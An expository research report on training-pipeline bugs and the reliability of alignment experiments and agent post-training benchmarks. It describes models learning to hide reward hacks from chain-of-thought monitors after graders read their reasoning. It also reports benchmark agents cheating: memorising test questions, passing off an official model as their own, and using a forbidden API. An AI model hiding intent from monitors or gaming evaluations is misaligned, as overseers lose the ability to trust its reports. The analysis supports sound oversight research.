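The clearest sign was the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient. In OpenRLHF, the norm was much too small with the faulty offloading. After the repair, it matched the norm in both OpenRLHF with the optimizer on the GPU and verl with PyTorch's FSDP. Moving the optimizer to another processor should not change the gradient, so the difference within OpenRLHF pointed to the offloading code. The verl run was a check that the GPU version was correct.

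Comparing frameworks can expose a bug only if at least one of them doesn't run the faulty code. An engineer who compared OpenRLHF with TRL or LLaMA-Factory, with offloading on in all of them, could have found that their incorrect results closely agreed. When frameworks disagree, finding the cause also takes work. *Ekka* (2026), a study of inference frameworks, found that developers compared their program with another one in about half of the accuracy bugs it examined, and that matching up the intermediate values was laborious.

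A test that takes fewer resources is to compare two settings of the same program that should give the same result. In 2026, a user found a different DeepSpeed bug this way, described in DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1*. The user split a batch of 64 examples across two GPUs, either as 16 micro-batches of 2 per GPU or as 4 micro-batches of 8. After ten updates from the same seed, the losses were 6.896 and 6.999. At one step, the gradient norm was 17.0 in one run and 1.35 in the other. Without DeepSpeed, the losses differed by only 0.0002.

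In this case, DeepSpeed averaged the gradients across GPUs before it had added the last micro-batch. Each GPU then updated its share of the weights using only its own gradient for that micro-batch. If there are $W$ GPUs and $m$ micro-batches, the part of the gradient that goes missing is

$$\frac{W-1}{W}\cdot\frac1m$$

With two GPUs, this is 3% for 16 micro-batches and 12.5% for 4, so the two settings diverged. The same test would probably have caught the offloading bug, since the amount of missing data also depended on the number of micro-batches.

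DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes another bug in the offloading code, which kept only the last gradient when gradients were accumulated in a different way. On a three-layer network, the weights differed by up to 0.002, about twice the learning rate, from those of a run without offloading. After the fix, the difference was less than a hundred-millionth. The developer also added a test that compares offloaded and ordinary training, which helps protect Limozin's fix too.

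### Standard training after the fixes

Limozin's group then compared the published methods with the standard pipeline of SFT followed by RL, which they trained entirely in verl. SFT ran for three epochs on 46,000 expert solutions. The RL stage used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty and ran for 500 steps with eight rollouts for each of 128 prompts.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the standard pipeline averaged 57.0 over six mathematics benchmarks. The best mixed-policy method, SRFT, had 53.2. SFT alone scored 52.2, although the verl run in the bug experiment had 53.8, so scores from the two experiments should not be compared directly. The gap was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B:

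| Method | MATH-500 | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 34.6 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 35.4 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 40.1 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 40.6 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 47.8 | 21.5 |
| SFT alone | 68.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT followed by RL | 78.6 | 43.7 |

Here SFT alone beats every mixed-policy method by at least 12 points. The training rewards suggest that without SFT, the Llama model solved too few problems to learn much from its own rollouts. After SFT, it began RL with a reward of about 60% and kept improving, whereas the rewards for LUFFY and ReLIFT stayed below 30% for all 500 steps. Adding one expert solution to seven failed rollouts helps, but much less than a full SFT stage.

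Mixed-policy training did not save computation either. When Limozin's group shortened the RL stage on Qwen to 50 steps and raised the learning rate fivefold, the model still averaged 55.6. They estimate that SFT and RL together took 55% of the computation LUFFY needed.

### Why only the baselines suffered

The bugs were in general SFT code. LUFFY's SFT baseline was trained with OpenRLHF, while its mixed-policy training ran in separate RL code that avoided the faulty path. If both had lost the same share of their gradients, their ranking might have stayed the same. Because only the baseline lost them, the bug produced a difference that looked like the benefit of a new method.

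The papers also weren't independent. Prefix-RFT took its SFT baselines from LUFFY, and HPT reports that it followed earlier work as closely as possible. Their agreement that SFT was weak was therefore not much stronger evidence than a single paper's result. Researchers usually investigate when their own method does badly, but a weak baseline gives them less reason to look for a bug. An AI agent using the same library versions would have got the same misleading result, even if its own training script had no bugs.

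The evidence is weaker for some papers than for others. ReLIFT used LLaMA-Factory, but its exact configuration is not public, and HPT gives few details of its SFT. Limozin's group therefore assumed that both had inherited the optimizer bug. SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used.

SRFT is also the closest competitor on Qwen, and its score comes from its own paper rather than a new run. That score would be hard to check, because *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that SRFT training kept collapsing with the version in HPT's public code. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, SRFT still had the higher average, 62.5 against 59.9 for the standard pipeline. The Llama scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT also come from their papers, which used a different chat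 template, so the prompt format may explain part of the Llama gap.

The corrected comparison covers two models and only mathematical training data. It undermines the published claim that mixing SFT and RL beats doing them in sequence, but a mixed stage might still help a model that has already had proper SFT. None of the papers tested this, because they presented their methods as replacements for the two-stage pipeline.

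### Bugs in distributed training frameworks

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 resolved bugs: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in Megatron-LM. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect behavior and failed builds. The most common causes were misuse of programming interfaces, incorrect implementations, configuration errors and missing input checks. Some causes, such as faulty communication between machines, were specific to distributed training.

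It was hard to infer a bug's cause from its symptoms, because almost every type of cause could lead to a crash, incorrect behavior, a failed build or poor performance. In one DeepSpeed case, users saw warnings from a feature that they had turned off. They first suspected the warning code, but the program was sending FP16 data as if it were BF16, which produced infinite gradients. Reproducing a bug could also require expensive hardware. One bug appeared only with a large model on eight 80 GB GPUs and a terabyte of main memory.

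Fixes were often short once developers knew the cause, with 48% changing ten lines of code or fewer. About 6% of the bugs stayed open for more than a month and drew more than ten comments.

The sample probably understates silent faults, because it includes only bugs that had been reported and fixed. The offloading bug was already in DeepSpeed in 2025 but could not have been counted. By contrast, when a missing attribute in DeepSpeed's gradient accumulation crashed OpenRLHF, users complained, and one called it "a serious bug".

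Testing the model before training would not have helped much either. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that checks a PyTorch model on a single batch. Of 27 real silent bugs from two collections, such a tool could not catch 21, because they were in the training loop, the data pipeline, the distributed code or the framework itself.

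## Google's misplaced penalty and the reliability of alignment experiments

The DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF bugs were discovered because they lowered test scores. Other faults don't affect scores but change how a model behaves or what it writes about its behavior. Google described one such fault in its October 2026 safety documents for Gemini 4 Argon.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, it might write code that recognizes the unit tests and returns the expected values. Monitoring works only as long as training doesn't create an incentive for the model to leave its plans out of the text.

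In one Google run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. It should have depended only on the solution, meaning the final answer and any actions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The error was probably letting the grader read the model's reasoning, since Google's comparison run differed in hiding it. This is separate from which tokens the trainer updates. In GRPO, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so penalizing a hacked solution also makes the reasoning that led to it less likely. But if the grader reads only the solution, the model gains nothing by leaving the hack out of its reasoning.

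Suppose a group has four rollouts, two of which are hacks. A correct solution earns 1 point, and so does a hack unless the grader detects it. One grader reads the code and detects both hacks. The other relies on the model's reasoning and misses the hack that doesn't appear there.

| Rollout | Advantage if the grader reads the code | Advantage if the grader relies on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1.73 | 1.00 |
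| Honest and wrong | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Hack, discussed openly | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Hack, not mentioned | −0.58 | 1.00 |

With the second grader, a silent hack is worth as much as an honest solution.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. An engineer who tracked only the terms in the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

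The 61% drop in vocabulary also overstates how many hacks went unmentioned. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, then unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop must therefore have another cause, such as briefer or milder mentions of each hack.

In the comparison run with hidden thoughts, hacking terms stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the misplaced penalty suppressed them. The comparison is weaker evidence about the 26%, because hacking can also increase in ordinary RL. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* had already found the same pattern in a planned experiment in 2025, where penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehavior in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

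### Similar faults at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that the reward code had access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The safety nonprofit Redwood Research examined the case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same technical error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company's August 2026 risk report covers exposed reasoning again, along with other training faults.

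In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then scanned its past runs with a new automatic detector and found that graders had read the reasoning in some of them, including 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outsiders had not been able to detect this from the models' behavior.

Redwood Research suggests that someone at Anthropic could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random inputs to the reward function. The chance of success depends on how common the fault is:

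| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three models | About 8% | Over 99.9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Anthropic, earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

The reader also has to know that reasoning should not be in the input. For rarer faults, Redwood Research proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a finished rollout and checks whether the reward changes. The test needs no training. If the grader is a language model, though, its scores vary even when the input is the same, so the test can miss a small effect.

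That problem limits what OpenAI could conclude about the damage. OpenAI reported that graders with access to the reasoning gave about the same rewards as graders without it, and that a score for how well monitors can read the models' reasoning stayed roughly constant. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the score did not change. OpenAI inferred from these results that a substantial effect was unlikely.

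Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and says the evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have raised. But graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed only about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If slight prompt differences make graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that access to the reasoning changes 1% of the scores.

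The review also describes a harmful effect that OpenAI's tests would not detect. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks down only those. That is 15 in every million trajectories overall (the review's own figure is ten times too high), but in a run of 100 million, the model would still be penalized 1,500 times for revealing this desire. It could learn to stop mentioning it without changing the rest of its reasoning, which would leave the monitoring score the same. The review estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that training suppressed signs of misalignment in roughly this way.

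### Training on a reward that is wrong on purpose

In these cases the reward was wrong by accident. Alignment researchers also use flawed rewards deliberately to see what a model learns from them. Their conclusions depend on the rest of the pipeline being correct.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small grid puzzles from 2017 for language models. The model sees a map made of text symbols and chooses moves. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which the model receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. For example, the puzzle Absent Supervisor has a short route through a hazard. The hidden reward always penalizes taking this route, but the observed reward penalizes it only when a supervisor is present.

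The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. In their view, the models were competent enough at the start to find a route that earned a reasonably high reward, and settled on it before discovering a safer one. Larger models, finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration and changes to the entropy bonus did not solve the problem.

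A badly configured pipeline can also make a policy settle too early. A clipping bound caused DAPO's early runs to lose their variety. Two puzzles in Çağatan and Zhao's training runs can serve as a check. Their observed and hidden rewards are identical, so a failure to learn them can't be due to a flawed reward. Training on the hidden reward would be a more direct check. If the same pipeline then found the safe route in Absent Supervisor, the flawed reward probably caused the earlier failure. Otherwise, the problem is probably in the model or the pipeline.

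### Runs in which nothing happens

Many of the faults described earlier would prevent an experiment from showing reward hacking, so a researcher who trains a model on an exploitable reward and sees no hacking may conclude without good evidence that such training is safe. For example, if the generator never receives the new weights, every rollout comes from the initial model, and the rate of hacking can't change.

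Even a correct pipeline can only reinforce behavior that the policy tries. For example, the RL stage in Limozin's comparison sampled 512,000 rollouts. If the initial model tries a certain hack once in 10,000 rollouts, the run should contain about 50 examples, unless training makes the hack rarer. If the model tries it once in 10 million, there is a 95% chance that the hack never occurs, in which case we can't learn from the run whether RL would have reinforced it.

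Experimenters can avoid this by introducing the hack themselves. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* does this while trying to reproduce, with open models and tools, the finding that models that learn to cheat on coding tasks also become misaligned in other ways. The models learned about hacks from the prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents. Hacking then appeared consistently across models and settings, but misalignment was severe on some evaluations and inconsistent across them. Because the models did learn to hack, a pipeline that taught them nothing can't explain why misalignment was missing on some evaluations, though differences from the original models and tasks still could.

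In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* tried to reproduce a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI for whether models learn to try to please their grader. The test uses synthetic documents to teach a model the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as its users or the law, then tracks whose preferences the model follows at different stages of RL. The effect did not appear in the open model Olmo 3. Because the experiment used Olmo's published checkpoints, a bug in the replicator's own RL can't explain the result. It could still mean that Olmo doesn't seek reward, that the model didn't absorb the documents, or that the effect was too small to measure. Quizzing the model on the documents would test the second possibility, and running the same code on a model already known to show the effect would help test the third.

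The number of samples also limits what a null result can show. If a behavior never appears in $n$ independent samples, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about $3/n$. With 1,000 samples that is 0.3%, so a model that mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of its responses could easily go undetected.

### Artifacts that look like behavior

The opposite mistake is to read a motive into behavior that a bug, a setting or a misunderstanding produced. Similarly, the bugs that weakened SFT baselines made new methods look better by comparison. This kind of mistake is easier to make with alignment results because researchers have to interpret the behavior as well as measure it.

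Before any training, Çağatan and Zhao tested larger models on the same puzzles. In one puzzle, where a model is supposed to let itself be interrupted, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score of 41. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded that it had collected the object. Judging by the score alone, a reader might have thought the model accepted being switched off.

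Some of the apparent hacking is open to similar doubts. In Absent Supervisor, all four models preferred the hazardous route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not taking advantage of its absence. In Boat Race, where the goal is to complete laps, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect the reward from one of them. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but it was a poor way to maximize reward, since it earned an observed reward of only 9, compared with 24 for the model that completed laps.

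The prompts did not state the goal. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22, which closed just over half the gap to Qwen3-235B-Thinking's 48. They conclude that the gap is not mainly due to the prompt, but for this model, not knowing the task seems to account for a large part of it.

In the open replication, models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack, but their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. Models trained without the penalty showed more misalignment. Someone who had run only the version with the penalty might have reported that RL teaches models to deceive their monitors.

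A simpler possible explanation is that the KL penalty discourages open talk of cheating more than it discourages the hack. It penalizes the policy for producing tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, and it normally covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Open talk of cheating is probably unlikely under that model, while the hack may take only a few tokens. The penalty could then have much the same effect as Google's grader, although no grader reads the reasoning. Applying the penalty only to the answer would test this. The reasoning would mislead a monitor whatever the cause, but if the penalty is responsible, the remedy would be to change a setting.

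The details of the KL code therefore affect the alignment result too. If an experimenter puts the $k_1$ estimate in the loss, the run has no KL penalty on average. It could show more misalignment and franker reasoning than a correct run, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute both to training with a KL penalty.

The most useful control is a second run that differs in one respect, such as Google's run with hidden thoughts. It needs enough seeds to show how much the behavior varies by chance. An experimenter can also check the training signal before the behavior changes. In the four-rollout example, comparing the average advantage of open and silent hacks would reveal the misplaced incentive in the first few batches. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

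All of these controls require someone to suspect a fault while the reward curve looks normal. Redwood Research expects accidents like Anthropic's to become more likely as companies hand AI development to AI agents. It argues that current agents mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, so they seem likely to miss such problems.

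## PostTrainBench: agents free to choose how to train

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI a small language model that had only been pretrained and told them to train it to score as high as possible on one benchmark. The instructions allowed any training method and did not mention RL, so the agents' choices are evidence about whether they use RL unprompted.

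### Ten hours on one GPU

The 28 tasks pair each of four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with each of seven benchmarks. The agent gets ten hours, one H100 GPU, internet access, a script that evaluates the model on the benchmark and another that shows the remaining time. It gets no starter code, training data or settings. It may not train on test questions, change the evaluation script or start from any other model. Afterward, a second agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex, checks the code for signs of cheating. If it flags a run, that run receives the base model's score.

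In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The base model solved none of the first 20. The agent found a public dataset of coding problems, wrote an SFT script, added a filter for more than 70 function names from the test, and started two passes over 203,178 examples. The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with 38% of the work done. The progress bar showed nine hours remaining, so the plan had never fit the time limit. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model scored 28.7%. A final attempt with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in API fees.

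An agent's overall score is a weighted average over the seven benchmarks. The weight of benchmark $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}}-s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the average score of the four base models and $s_i^{\text{official}}$ that of the versions their developers trained to follow instructions. Closing the whole gap on any one benchmark therefore adds the same amount, about 6.2 points.

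### What the March 2026 scores measure

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average in the March 2026 paper. The table compares it with the official models and with the base models, which Rank and colleagues also tested with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models with examples | Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
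| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (medical dialogue) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

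Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average score, but much of the gain came from teaching them to answer in the right format. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA, which is multiple choice. The base models scored 8.5% because many of their answers were unusable, and Opus 4.6 brought them up to the level of guessing. With the benchmark's weights, this improvement on GPQA accounts for a quarter of the total gain.

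Function calling, where the model must produce a call with exactly the right arguments, accounts for another third. The other six benchmarks contribute 17.5 points to Opus 4.6's average and 18.0 points to the average of the untrained models with examples in the prompt. So across those six, hours of training by the best agent did about as much as adding examples to the prompt.

Agents beat the official models on a few individual tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. But Google was training a general assistant, while the agent only had to improve one benchmark score and could let the model's other abilities get worse.

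### Later scores and versions

In the paper's ICML 2026 conference version, also called *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scores 27.9%. According to the changelog on the benchmark's website, Opus 4.7 took first place on April 24, 2026, and GPT-5.5 joined five days later. By September the benchmark was at version 1.2, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 43.8%, according to a third-party compilation of scores.

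The scores from 23.2% to 43.8% are not all directly comparable. Rank and colleagues planned to replace benchmarks as agents master them and to add newer base models. Either change would also alter the scoring weights and the official models' average, so 43.8% may not mean that agents have closed most of the gap to 51.1%. The rules for entrants have varied too. Some entries on the website are marked "reprompted", meaning a person told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. In March the team also reran tasks for five agents that had edited the chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's.

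The software around the model also affects its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 7.7% in the open-source program OpenCode. The research group Epoch AI charts the leaderboard on its *PostTrainBench* page, which shows the software each agent used. Scores from other groups are even harder to compare. GPT-5.4 scored 20.2% in the March paper and 26.2% in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026).

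A safer comparison keeps the base model fixed. In *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for the official model. Its model beat the official one on function calling (93.5% against 84%) but was far behind on creative writing and competition mathematics. These results are clearly better than what agents achieved in March. But if we again leave out function calling, GPT-5.6 Sol's model gets 29.5 points from the other benchmarks, compared with 28.7 for the untrained Qwen3-4B with examples in the prompt, based on the March paper's scores. On HumanEval, the untrained model did better (67.7% against 56.1%). Newer agents may still be getting most of their points by drawing out abilities the base model already has.

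### Cheating

The judge flagged 23 runs or scripts from five agents for contamination. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorize them. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and added "_custom" to the function names. Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received none.

Flagged runs get the base model's score, so cheating lowers an agent's average if detected and raises it if not. Opus 4.6 made only 12 attempts at HumanEval. If each flag belongs to a separate run, two-thirds of the scores behind its 24.7% are the base model's, and the figure is weak evidence of how well it can train a model to code. But the comparison with better prompting doesn't depend on this penalty, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gets only 16.9 points from the benchmarks other than function calling.

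The judge can also miss things. In one run, Opus 4.6 trained on a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval. Such contamination is hard to spot from the code and easy to introduce by accident.

Rank and colleagues stress that the best agent also cheated most often, so weaker models' desperation can't explain the cheating. Desperation does seem to explain two other cases. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B as its own work and noted in the script that every fine-tuning attempt had produced garbage. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API, spent hours on runs with garbled outputs, and then used the API anyway. By then, the rule was probably no longer in its context.

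### Which methods the agents chose

Rank and colleagues reviewed the training scripts from all runs. Every agent relied on SFT. None used PPO, and only one script used a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The only RL algorithm was GRPO, and only Claude agents used it. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of tasks, which would be about nine of its 28 runs, and Opus 4.6 in 3%, which would be two or three of its 84.

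Whenever the agents used GRPO, they ran it after SFT, with a reward that checked whether the final answer was correct. Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO on GPQA, HumanEval and the two mathematics benchmarks, while Opus 4.6 used it only on mathematics. Both therefore used RL only on tasks where a short program can grade the answer.

The agents differed more in how they ran SFT. GPT-5.3 Codex almost always used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights, while Gemini 3.1 Pro updated all the weights in about two-thirds of its tasks. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its script, and sometimes ten. The revisions changed the data, formatting and settings, but hardly ever the type of training. Rank and colleagues conclude that the agents treated the choice of method as settled.

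It isn't clear whether newer agents use RL more. The benchmark's website still gave figures on RL use only for the early 2026 models after Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had joined. The higher scores since then aren't clear evidence of more RL either, because an agent can gain many points with cleaner data and fewer crashes. *Agent² RL-Bench* is about RL, yet it found that supervised pipelines still dominated under fixed budgets, which hints that little has changed.

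### The case that SFT was the right choice

An agent that knew everything in the earlier sections might well have chosen SFT, because the base models failed mainly on format, and a few thousand examples of well-formed answers fix that quickly. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could get from 7.5% to about 30% with SFT, and that approaching 50% would probably take RL, distillation from stronger models or something new. The March agents all scored below 30%, so they still had room to improve with SFT.

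RL also gets little out of a model that almost never succeeds, because GRPO learns only from groups with both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight is mixed is

$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

At the base models' average of 1.7% on AIME, 13% of groups would provide a signal, so the agent would spend 87% of its generation time on groups without one. At their average of 20.4% on GSM8K, 84% of groups would provide a signal. The real shares are lower because some problems are much harder than others. It therefore makes sense to run SFT before GRPO, as the Claude agents did.

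The agent also has only one GPU, so the generator and the trainer have to share it, an arrangement that caused several of the weight-transfer faults described earlier. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the optimizer's state takes 48 GB of the H100's 80 GB unless the agent uses LoRA. One synchronous pipeline discussed earlier needed 97 seconds per step on six GPUs. At the same speed per GPU, ten hours on one GPU would allow only about 60 steps.

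Sixty steps of RL can be enough to help, though. Limozin's group tried a shortened RL stage of only 50 steps, and it still added about three points to what SFT alone had achieved. Their model was larger and had been through a much longer SFT stage, so a PostTrainBench agent couldn't count on the same gain.

### The case that they could not make RL work

Most agents left much of their ten hours unused, which suggests they did not carefully consider how to spend the time. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex took 53 minutes on average at medium reasoning effort and 99 minutes at high effort. Opus 4.5 kept going, but its scores leveled off after about five hours. It could have tried a GRPO stage in the second half at almost no risk, because it could have kept the SFT checkpoint and submitted that if RL made the model worse.

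Writing the GRPO code can't have been the main obstacle, since many of the agents used TRL's SFT trainer, and TRL also has a GRPO trainer whose main extra requirement is a reward function. Getting GRPO to work is harder. Several agents had trouble even with SFT, which is easier to debug. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended without usable weights, and Opus 4.5 lost more than half its time to the job that timed out. With GRPO, a flat reward could mean that the task is too hard, the temperature is wrong or the generator never received the new weights. An agent might reasonably give up on GRPO because of this, or never try it.

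The results of the one agent that used GRPO often are mixed:

| Agent | GRPO | AIME 2025 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 33% of tasks | 3.3 | 25.7 | 13.8 | 42.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% of tasks | 5.0 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 0.8 | 55.9 | 23.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 3.9 | 45.5 | 18.5 | 40.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 had the best HumanEval score of any agent, but only a couple of points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used no RL. On GSM8K it barely improved on the base models' 20.4%. Its GPQA score is the most suspicious, because GRPO with a correctness reward should soon teach a model to give valid answers, and valid guesses alone would score 25%. Either Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO on few of its GPQA tasks, or the runs failed, or it submitted a model other than the one trained with GRPO. The table can't show whether RL helped, because the scores are averages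 over four models from a single run of each task, and Rank and colleagues don't compare scores before and after the GRPO stage.

Neither explanation fits all of this. SFT was the right way to start, and probably the right choice for an agent with only 20 minutes left. But an agent that stops after one of its ten hours has not weighed SFT against RL for the remaining nine. Its choice of SFT looks more like habit, since SFT scripts are common on the internet and so in the agents' training data. And because most agents never tried RL, PostTrainBench is only weak evidence that they would have failed at it.

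A direct test would take an agent's finished SFT checkpoint, give the agent its unused hours, and compare GRPO with more SFT. Another approach is to require the agent to use RL. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this on a small scale in 2024 with RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on open-ended machine learning research. One of its tasks is to tune GPT-2 by RL. An agent's score on such a task reflects how well it can do RL, whether or not it would have chosen that method.

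## Agent² RL-Bench: agents asked to build online reinforcement learning

In PostTrainBench, agents could score well without letting the model act and learn from the result. *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, which researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere published in April 2026 and revised in May, makes this harder. Some of its tasks take place in an interactive environment. The rules still allow SFT, but to use RL on these tasks, an agent has to build a loop in which the policy acts, the environment responds, and the trainer updates the policy on the outcome.

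### Six tasks on three levels

The benchmark has six tasks on three levels, and each level adds something that the pipeline has to handle:

- **Rule-based training:** The data are fixed and a program grades the answers.
- **Judge-based optimization:** A judge, typically another language model, scores the answers, so the reward is noisier and easier to exploit.
- **Closed-loop online RL:** The pipeline has to collect whole episodes from the current policy while training goes on.

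Each run starts in an isolated workspace with a base model, task data, instructions and a grading interface. The agent trains a model, submits it, sees the score and tries again until the budget runs out. The benchmark records every submission and code change, and a second program turns these records into a report on the run. The code history can show whether a low score came from an RL loop that failed or from the agent never writing one.

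Repeated grading inflates the final score, because an agent that keeps its highest-scoring submission is selecting partly for luck. If the score has a standard error of 2 points and the agent submits ten equally good models, the highest score will on average be about 3 points too high.

The developers tested five agent systems with six language models as "drivers", meaning the model that makes the agent's decisions.

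### From 4.85% to 93.28% on ALFWorld

ALFWorld is a set of text games about household tasks, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* reports that in the most successful run, an agent raised a model's success rate on these games from 4.85% to 93.28%. The paper's April version gave the starting rate as 5.97%.

These percentages fit ALFWorld's 134 "unseen" test games. A score of 93.28% is 125 games, and 5.97% is 8. The revised starting score works out to 6.5 games, so it is presumably an average over multiple evaluations. With 134 games, the standard error of the final score is about 2 points, so evaluation noise can't explain an 88-point gain.

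The agent first ran SFT as a warm-up and then GRPO with online rollouts. The warm-up matters because, even if all games were equally hard, only a third of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures at a success rate of 4.85%, compared with 99% at a success rate of 50%. Failed episodes are also slow, because with the usual limit of 50 actions, an episode that never reaches its goal takes about five times as long as one that succeeds in ten.

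The GRPO stage then has to collect each rollout over many turns, roughly like this:

1. The generator starts several episodes of the same game.
2. The policy reads the task, the recent history and the latest observation, and writes an action, such as opening a cabinet.
3. The game carries out the action and returns a new observation, which the pipeline adds to the episode.
4. The episode ends when the policy reaches the goal or runs out of actions, and the pipeline gives it a reward.

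The trainer then updates the policy as usual. It keeps the game's text in the context but leaves it out of the loss, because the policy did not generate it.

The SFT warm-up may have supplied most of the 88-point gain, so the gain doesn't measure what RL added. Chen and Chen (2026) note in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* that SFT on expert demonstrations has taken 7-billion-parameter models to between 70% and 90% on ALFWorld. The April version of the benchmark's paper calls the agent "RL-only", and the May version more accurately calls the run "RL-oriented". Still, ALFWorld was the one task on which online RL produced the best final model, so RL must have added something that the supervised attempts lacked.

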